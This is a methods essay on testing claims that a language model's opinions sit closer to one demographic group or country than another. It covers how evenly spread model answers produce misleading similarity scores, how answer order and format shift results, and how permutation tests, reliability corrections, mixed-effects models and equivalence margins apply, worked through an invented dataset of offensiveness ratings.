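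An even average doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives both answers equal probability each time it is asked. If a model always chooses option A, it will answer "male" whenever "male" is listed first and "female" whenever "female" is listed first, which averages to 50/50 across the two orders.

### How even answers produce a closest group

Suppose half of group A and 90% of group B answer yes to a yes-or-no poll question. A model that knows nothing about the subject gives each answer a probability of 50%. With two options, the earth mover's distance is the difference between the shares of "yes". The model's similarity is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 with group A, which is perfect alignment by this measure, and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 with group B.

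A third group, C, in which only 10% answer yes, also gets 0.6, so the model looks equally close to two groups with opposite views.

The problem remains if the model does have a slight lean:

| Group (yes/no) | Model answers 50/50 | Model answers 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| A (50/50) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B (90/10) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C (10/90) | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The second model leans towards B's majority view but still looks closer to A. It would have to answer yes more than 70% of the time to look closer to B.

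Divided groups have an advantage because the model is compared with each group's whole distribution of answers. If the comparison were with one person at a time, a model that answers by tossing a fair coin would match a random member of any of the three groups half the time.

On a longer scale, a group can also score as more similar to a model because its answers are near the middle. If a model spreads its answers evenly over a five-point scale, its similarity is 0.7 with a group that unanimously picks the midpoint and 0.5 with a group that unanimously picks one end.

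Real surveys show the same pattern. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models looked closest to the US states whose census answers were spread most evenly across the options. They found a similar trend in the Pew polls behind OpinionQA and in two sets of international surveys. In the Pew polls, low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic respondents have the most even answers within their demographic categories, and these are the groups that the base models had seemed to represent. Widowed people and those aged 65 or over have the least even answers.

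Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the answers to each question in a random order, and the ranking of groups stayed largely the same. That doesn't count against the evenness explanation, because the ranking would also be stable if it depended mainly on how divided each group was.

Their check is more relevant to the liberal lean of OpenAI's later models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this lean could come from biases such as the preference for A. But if the order is random, A is a liberal answer on some questions and a conservative one on others, so a preference for A should not consistently favour liberals. Evenly spread probabilities are also a poor explanation for the lean of text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer.

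### What shuffling would show about an even-handed model

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 respondents each. If we shuffle group membership, both new groups will answer yes about 70% of the time, and the even-handed model will be about equally close to both. The real gap of 0.4 will be far larger than any shuffled gap, so its p-value will be as small as the number of shuffles allows. The test correctly detects that the groups answer differently, but it cannot detect that the model has no opinion.

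A version of the label shuffle would detect this case. We keep the group's answers in place and reassign the model's answers at random among questions with the same number of options. The model answers every question identically, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is 1.

But the slightly leaning model could pass this test. If it answers 60/40 in favour of whichever answer is more popular, shuffling will usually reduce its similarity to the groups, so the p-value will be small with enough questions. The model's answers then track something about public opinion, which satisfies the weakest of the four alignment claims. It can still score as most similar to the most divided group, whatever that group thinks.

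### Do later models still answer evenly?

The 43 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, and some were exceptions to the pattern. In the Pew polls, when the answer choices were in their original order, the scores of Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models did not track how evenly each group's responses were spread.

Later chat models often have the opposite tendency. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary Americans and asked it to answer OpinionQA questions as each person would. They ran each pairing of person and question 50 times, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the pairings. They also compared base models with their chat versions in three model families. In all three, the chat version was worse at producing a requested spread of answers.

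If a model always answers yes, its similarity is 0.5 with group A, 0.9 with group B and 0.1 with group C. Divided groups no longer have an advantage, and the model looks closest to a group whose members nearly all answer yes. Something similar happened with text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

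The finding about even answers may therefore not hold for newer models, and it also depends on how researchers collect the answers. If a model always chooses the first option, its answers look unanimous when the options stay in one order and evenly split when researchers average over all orders.

Researchers can also ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer. When Jang and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's error was less than half as large as when they combined its answers for the imaginary people. But this tests whether a model can predict the public's answers, which a pollster can do without agreeing with them.

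Some rankings persist across models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models, which score possible replies during the training of other models, on OpinionQA. It reports that each demographic group had a similar rank for every reward model. This could happen because the groups differ in how divided they are, or because the models learned from similar data. Other gaps between groups are tiny in some models. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Claude 3.5's unadjusted scores for four age groups ranged only from 92.1 to 92.6, while a small model, OLMo 2 7B, had scores from 62.1 to 68.9. People aged 65 or over had the lowest score in both models.

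### Changing the format

The same questions arise about countries in international surveys. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined whether a model's apparent closeness to a culture persists when the format changes, extends to other topics and responds to prompting. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

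The first test used 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Some prompts reversed the order of the answer options, and others requested the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

A shift of that size can change which country looks closest. Suppose country A's average answer to a question is 0.45 and country B's is 0.70. A model that answers 0.50 is closer to A, but if a new format moves its answer to 0.65, the model is closer to B.

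Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models don't state directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models to choose between the letters. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term thinking (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but almost none on preferences about hierarchy (0.015).

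To test these effects, they shuffled the ratings between formats 10,000 times. A permutation test works well here because the null hypothesis is that the format makes no difference. However, the researcher must have tried more than one format. If every answer comes from the same questionnaire, shuffling the answers cannot show what another questionnaire would have produced.

The choice of options can matter even more. A 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, using questions that forced it to choose between saving people from two countries. When Khan and colleagues offered four answers that all expressed a preference, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries. A permutation test on the forced choices could have found highly significant differences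 between countries without revealing that GPT-4o would choose "no preference" if it could. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no lean, because a model may favour one country only when it has to choose.

### Other topics

Khan and colleagues next tested whether similarity on a few cultural values predicts similarity on others. Models answered a questionnaire on six cultural dimensions as if they were from each of 65 countries. The researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension groupings little better than chance.

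But real people's answers gave much the same result, so this is a reason to distrust short questionnaires in general. The models' groupings are also hard to interpret because each of the five models answered for a different set of 13 countries. Two countries could end up in different groups because different models had answered for them.

OpinionQA gives more direct evidence about differences between topics. Santurkar and colleagues checked how often the group closest to a model on one topic, such as religion or crime, was also the closest group overall. The share ranged from 39% to 62% across the nine models. Picking the closest group on each topic at random would give about 24%, averaged over the 12 demographic traits. The models were more consistent than chance but far from fully consistent. For example, text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion.

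A permutation test on one topic can't detect such changes, because its result applies only to the questions in the data.

### Prompting a model to answer as someone else

For the third test, Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. The researchers concluded that people from other countries are a better guide to a country's views than a model imitating its people.

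This comparison may be unfair to the models, because the human answers are presumably national averages, while a model gives one answer to each question. Suppose two countries' averages typically differ by 0.15, and a typical resident differs from their own country's average by 0.30. That resident would be twice as far from the national average as another country's average is. The ratio of 1.94 could therefore be no larger than an ordinary resident's, although 6.14 looks too large to explain this way.

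The researchers report a p-value of 0.0 for both prompts, which a permutation test can't validly give. More importantly, the null hypothesis was that distances between models and people have the same distribution as distances between countries. Rejecting it shows the models' answers differ from national averages, which could be true even if prompting worked fairly well.

A different shuffle would test whether naming a country in the prompt moves the model's answers toward that country's. We could randomly reassign the country names attached to the model's answers, so that the answers it gave "as Japan" might be compared with another country's. We would then check whether the answers are closest to the named country's more often with the real names than with the shuffled ones. If the names in the prompts didn't affect the answers, the real names would usually produce about as many matches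 as the shuffled ones.

### The case for surveys

Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make survey-based evaluations "fundamentally invalid", and that measured alignment may be stable in particular circumstances. Other researchers have found circumstances in which it is stable.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to state how opinion divides on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They scored each model's similarity to 66 countries, then shuffled the answer options and repeated the scoring. Across the models, the correlation between the two sets of country scores ranged from 0.966 to 0.997, and GPT-5's scores were the most stable.

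This is good evidence that the ranking of countries doesn't depend much on answer order when models state percentages, but it doesn't show that the models share the top countries' views. A model that always stated an even split would get the same country scores in any order, so the correlation would be 1.

For a more informative comparison, Liu and colleagues also averaged the answers of all the countries and measured how close each country was to that average. DeepSeek-R1's similarity to Chile was high (0.895), but the international average was even closer to Chile. Chile's high score may therefore mean only that its opinions are fairly typical. Against this baseline, DeepSeek-R1 was unusually close to some developed countries and further than expected from most others, including Egypt and Myanmar. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) likewise recommends allowing for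 models' tendency to give answers near the global average.

Prompting also worked better in this study. GPT-5's similarity with China rose from 0.835 to 0.895 when the prompt asked it to answer as a Chinese person. Using a country's language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Part of the difference from the earlier results may be that the models stated percentages, which avoids comparing one answer with a national average. But as with GPT-4o's estimates of American opinion, a better match may show knowledge of a country's views more than a tendency to express them.

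The broadest conclusions seem to survive changes of wording better than precise ones. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models on ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of cultural values. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompts)/(variation between models),

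with each variation measured as a standard deviation. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations, so one run of the questionnaire often can't separate a model from the others. Changing the prompt's tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

Yet all ten models that gave enough answers to be on the map were in the half that emphasises self-expression, where many Western countries are. Noise can hide the differences between models without hiding a tendency they share. The models' positions varied widely within that half, from 0.88 to 6.05 on the horizontal axis, so "Western" describes them only loosely.

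Many researchers now try to cancel order effects by asking each question with the options in both directions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) does this after finding that reversing the options changed a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also uses both directions, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, supports varying the order across trials. Averaging across both directions removes a consistent lean towards the first or last option, but it can also make a model that chooses only by position look moderate. The size of the change between orders is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

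Even a stable questionnaire result may not predict how a model writes. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether the opinions a model leans toward on multiple-choice questions would also appear in conversation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that asking commercial models to adopt a cultural or demographic role brought their answers to one values questionnaire closer to people's, but did not consistently bring their responses to open-ended tasks closer.

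## How to test a claim that a model is closer to one group

To show that a model is closer to one group than another, a researcher needs more than a correlation with one group's labels. The researcher has to compare how closely the model matches each group, check that the gap isn't just noise, and find out whether it recurs with other posts and other people. The tests below do this in order, using one small invented dataset whose right answers we know.

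### A dataset with known answers

Nine people, six from group A and three from group B, rate 16 posts from 1 (not offensive) to 7 (very offensive). Two models rate the same posts.

| Post | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | B1 | B2 | B3 | Neutral model | Leaning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
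| 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
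| 11 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Every human label starts at 4. The baseline adds 1 on the first eight posts, which people in general find more offensive, and subtracts 1 on the last eight. Members of A add half a point on posts 1–4 and 9–12 and subtract half a point on the rest, while members of B do the opposite. Each person also adds or subtracts 1.5 in a personal pattern that has zero correlation with the baseline, the group shift and everyone else's pattern.

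The neutral model follows the baseline, so it is exactly midway between the two groups' views. The leaning model also includes A's shift. The neutral model's labels correlate at 0.78 with A's averages and 0.71 with B's. The leaning model's labels correlate at 0.87 with A's averages and 0.56 with B's. All four correlations are significant at the 0.05 level in a label-shuffling test, and both models look closer to A.

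### Shuffle group membership

The first test shuffles group membership. All nine people judged the same posts, so any three of them could serve as "group B", which gives 84 possible assignments. We recompute the correlation gap for each one.

For the leaning model, no other assignment gives a gap as large as the real gap of 0.31, so the one-sided p-value is 1/84, or 0.012. For the neutral model, the real gap is 0.08, and 66 of the 84 assignments give a gap at least that large, so the p-value is 0.79.

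The neutral model looks closer to the larger group in all 84 assignments, by 0.10 on average, because an average over six people contains less noise than an average over three. The shuffle keeps the group sizes, so it accounts for this advantage, but Steiger's Z doesn't. If the same pattern continued over 300 posts, Steiger's Z for the neutral model would be about 2.3, with a p-value of 0.02.

The null hypothesis is that profiles are unrelated to labels among people who judged the same posts, and the test assumes that those people are exchangeable. The test requires each person's profile and a record of who gave each label. If people judged different batches of posts, the researcher should shuffle profiles within each batch and average the gaps across batches.

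A small p-value can still mislead, because one group may simply agree more among themselves. The test also says nothing about other posts.

### Give both groups the same amount of noise

The shuffle gives a fair p-value for the neutral model, but the gap of 0.08 is still a misleading estimate. To use equal numbers of annotators, we can draw three of A's six members, correlate their averages with the model's labels, and repeat this for all 20 possible trios. Alternatively, we can keep all the annotators and divide each correlation by the square root of the group's reliability.

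We can estimate reliability from the table by computing the variance among a group's labels on each post (dividing by the number of annotators minus one) and averaging it over the posts. This gives 2.25 for both groups. Dividing by the number of annotators gives the noise variance of each group's averages, 2.25/6 = 0.375 for A and 2.25/3 = 0.75 for B. The averages have variances of 1.625 and 2 across posts, so their reliabilities are 1 − 0.375/1.625 = 0.77 and 1 − 0.75/2 = 0.625.

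| | Neutral, A | Neutral, B | Gap | Leaning, A | Leaning, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Three from each group | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Corrected for reliability | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

The neutral model's gap disappears with either method, but most of the leaning model's gap remains. The null hypothesis is now that the model correlates equally with both groups' true scores. We can test it by repeating the membership shuffle with the adjusted gap as the statistic.

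Drawing equal numbers of annotators from each group removes the effect of group size, but it equalises the noise only if the level of agreement within each group is the same. The reliability correction allows for different levels of agreement, but assumes that annotators' errors are independent. It also needs at least two annotators from each group on many of the posts, but many comments in POPQUORN have only one Black annotator.

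With small groups, the corrected values are unstable. If we had estimated B's reliability as 0.5 instead of 0.625, the neutral model's corrected correlation with B would have been 1.0 instead of 0.89. An even lower estimate would have given an impossible value above 1.

### Subtract the consensus

Even with equal noise, a correlation with a group mostly reflects the baseline. To isolate the part that distinguishes the groups, we can ask whether the model departs from the consensus in A's direction or in B's. For each post:

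1. Average the labels of three members of A, and average B's labels.
2. Take the midpoint of the two averages as the consensus.
3. Multiply (model's label − consensus) by (A's average − B's average).

The model's *lean score* is the mean of these products over the posts. It is positive if the model tends to be above the consensus where A is above B, and below it where A is below B.

On post 2, the average label from annotators A1 to A3 is 5 and B's average is 4, so the consensus is 4.5. The leaning model's label is 6, which gives (6 − 4.5) × (5 − 4) = 1.5. Over all 16 posts, the leaning model scores 0.5, the same as a model that always gave A's true score. The neutral model scores 0. Its labels correlate with both groups' labels because it follows their shared baseline, but it leans towards neither group.

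The null hypothesis is that the model's departures from the consensus are unrelated to the direction in which the groups differ. A membership shuffle that averages the score over all 20 trios gives a one-sided p-value of 0.012 for the leaning model and 0.25 for the neutral one. The score measures the direction and size of the lean.

The model's score depends heavily on how the researcher calculates the consensus. If we use all six members of A in step 1, the neutral model's score rises to 0.19, more than a third of the way to a full lean towards A, because B's noisier average pulls the consensus away from the model. If we instead average over all nine people, the consensus contains twice as many As as Bs, and the neutral model scores −0.17, an apparent lean towards B.

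The score also assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way. If A's members used more of the scale than B's, a model that used even more of it would appear to lean towards A. A researcher who cares only about the pattern of labels should first rescale the model's labels to have the same average and spread as the consensus.

Movva and colleagues also removed the baseline when they tested whether GPT-4 could predict how groups would differ. But they measured what a model can predict about groups, while the lean score uses the labels the model gives by default.

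### Let both posts and annotators vary

So far the posts have stayed fixed. To see why that matters, we can average the squared difference between each person's label and the leaning model's label over the 16 posts. The average is 2.5 for every member of A and 3.5 for every member of B. If we compare these nine averages, the gap of 1 looks certain because everyone in a group has the same average.

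But the gap varies widely between posts. The model is closer to B by 4 on post 13, and closer to A by 4 on each of posts 14, 15 and 16. A t-test on the 16 gaps gives a standard error of 0.58 and a one-sided p-value of 0.054. Another 16 posts of the same kind could show no gap.

Herbert Clark drew psychologists' attention to this problem in 1973. He argued that words and sentences have their own peculiarities, just as people do, so a result from one set of words may not extend to others (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013, *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*). Psychologists went on making the same mistake with other materials. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) gives the example of experiments that use pictures of particular Black and White people to draw conclusions about how participants respond to Black and White people in general.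 *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would doubt a brain imaging study that compared five people with five others, yet many studies compare equally small sets of stimuli.

The usual solution is a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that treats some factors as fixed and others as random. Groups A and B are fixed, because a repeat of the study would compare the same two groups. Posts and annotators are random, because a repeat would use new ones. For our data, the regression is

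squared difference = overall average + group effect + annotator's offset + post's offset + post's own group gap + remainder.

In R's lme4 package, the formula is `distance ~ group + (1 | annotator) + (group | post)`. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, classify designs by which factors overlap. In ours, each person belongs to one group, but both groups judge every post.

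It is easy to leave out the term that lets the gap between groups vary from post to post. The post's offset accounts for a post on which everyone is far from the model, but not for the model being closer to B on post 13 and closer to A on post 14. In simulations, Barr and colleagues found that leaving out terms of this kind can produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives.

The analysis must treat both annotators and posts as random because adding more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. With unlimited annotators but only these 16 posts, the standard error of the leaning model's gap would still be 0.26. If people's average squared differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, then with six people in A and three in B, the standard error would be at least 0.5 × √(1/6 + 1/3) = 0.35, even with a million posts.

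Uncertainty grows further when the same people label a whole batch of items. Pandita and colleagues studied a toxicity dataset in which the same annotators judged all 20 comments in a batch. A simulated difference in accuracy between two models reached significance with 500 labels when they resampled annotators separately for each comment, but required 2,500 labels when they resampled whole batches with their annotators.

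The mixed-effects model tests the null hypothesis that the group effect is zero across all the posts and annotators that the samples represent. The test assumes that the posts and annotators are random samples and that their offsets roughly follow a bell curve. The data must identify each post and annotator and include posts that both groups judged.

With only three people in group B, the data give little information about how much B's members differ. In our dataset, the regression would probably estimate no variation between annotators within a group, so its standard error would reflect only the posts. Squared differences are also larger for groups whose members disagree. If B's members had personal patterns of 2 points instead of 1.5, B's average squared difference from both models would rise by 1.75, even if the view its members share stayed the same. Subtracting each group's average variance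 within posts removes this effect. For the leaning model, it leaves 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25 for A and 3.5 − 2.25 = 1.25 for B.

To test whether group membership explains the gap, a researcher can add age, recruitment site or measured attitudes to the regression. If the gap remains, those factors don't account for it, though an unmeasured factor still could.

### State a margin before claiming no difference

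The neutral model's gap in squared difference is exactly 0, with a standard error of 0.27 over the 16 posts. That alone doesn't establish that the model is equally close to both groups. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends choosing a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and testing whether the data rule out a gap at least that large in either direction. The null hypothesis is now that such a gap exists.

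The test consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. For the neutral model, that interval runs from −0.48 to 0.48.

Whether the model passes depends on the margin, the smallest gap we decide beforehand would matter. A model that gave A's true scores would have a gap of 1, so we might set the margin at half of that, 0.5. The neutral model then passes narrowly, with a p-value of 0.044. With a margin of 0.25 it fails, even though the observed gap is zero. We would need about 150 posts of this kind to give it an 80% chance of passing with the smaller margin.

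These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of posts. If people also vary by 0.5 within each group, the total standard error is √(0.27² + 0.35²), or about 0.45. The interval then widens to roughly ±0.8, and the model fails the test with either margin.

Some fields have a natural margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites back pain research in which patients said they felt slightly better at a difference of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. But researchers often lack such a benchmark. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports no clear basis for one and uses a tenth of a standard deviation. For a content moderation model, a researcher could choose the margin by working out how large a gap would change which posts the platform removes.

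In a large dataset, a gap can be significantly different from zero and still fall inside the margin. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology study of how repetition affects belief, describes such effects as too small to care about. The gender gaps of 0.03 or less in Measuring Hate Speech and SBIC might also count as too small, but only if a researcher had set a margin beforehand.

Tests for replacing human annotators with models also use margins. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining annotators. The model gets a small allowance because it costs less. It passes if, for at least half of the annotators, its score is significantly higher than the annotator's score minus the allowance, after a correction for multiple tests. With only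 three annotators, as in group B, the share it beats can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The test by Omar and colleagues allows a larger loss of agreement where people disagree more, which makes it too easy to pass when human agreement is very low. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among the Asian women in DICES-350 was 0.073, so a pass in that group would mean little.

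Neither test shows that a model is equally close to every group. Omar and colleagues simulated a large group and a small one with different views. A model that followed the large group usually passed, but one that followed the small group rarely did if the large group dominated the pool. They also propose a stricter version, which a model fails if it makes the labels agree too much, since that would hide differences between people. But even if a model passes this version within each group, the gap between groups hasn't been tested.

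### Repeat the study with the analysis fixed beforehand

Suppose nine new people judge 16 new posts, and the leaning model's results are exactly the same. Shuffling within each batch now gives 84 × 84 = 7,056 combined assignments. The real assignment has the largest average gap, so the p-value falls from 0.012 to 0.00014. The t-test over posts now uses 32 gaps, and its p-value falls from 0.054 to about 0.01.

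If the repeat changed only the posts or only the nine people judging them, it would show that the gap extends to other posts or to other people, but not to both. Even if both were new, all the judges might come from one recruiting site and share its peculiarities.

The gap between groups should also be reported for several reasonable prompts, because the prompt can affect the correlation as much as the choice of group does. When Movva and colleagues asked models for a rating alone, the correlation with the average annotator was 0.60 for Llama 3.1 and 0.56 for GPT-4. When they asked for an analysis first, the order reversed, with 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.61 for GPT-4. A new version of a model may also change the results, so a claim about "GPT-4" should name the exact version.

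Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results makes a model look better than it is. In the study by Omar and colleagues, models passed the replacement test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with one standard prompting method, and in 95 when the researchers counted each model's best method. Some of the increase may be real, since different tasks can suit different prompts, but picking the best of several noisy results would also raise the number. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their prompts on a companion dataset, DICES-990, before analysing DICES-350.

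Before collecting the new data, the researcher should write down the groups, the model version, the prompts, how labels will be combined, the statistic, the expected direction of the gap and the margin. In our example, two ways of combining labels, three prompts and three measures of closeness give 18 possible analyses. Even if the model were equally close to both groups, one of the 18 could easily produce a significant gap. The null hypothesis in the repeat is that the gap in the new data is zero or opposite to the expected direction, and only the planned analysis counts as a test of it.
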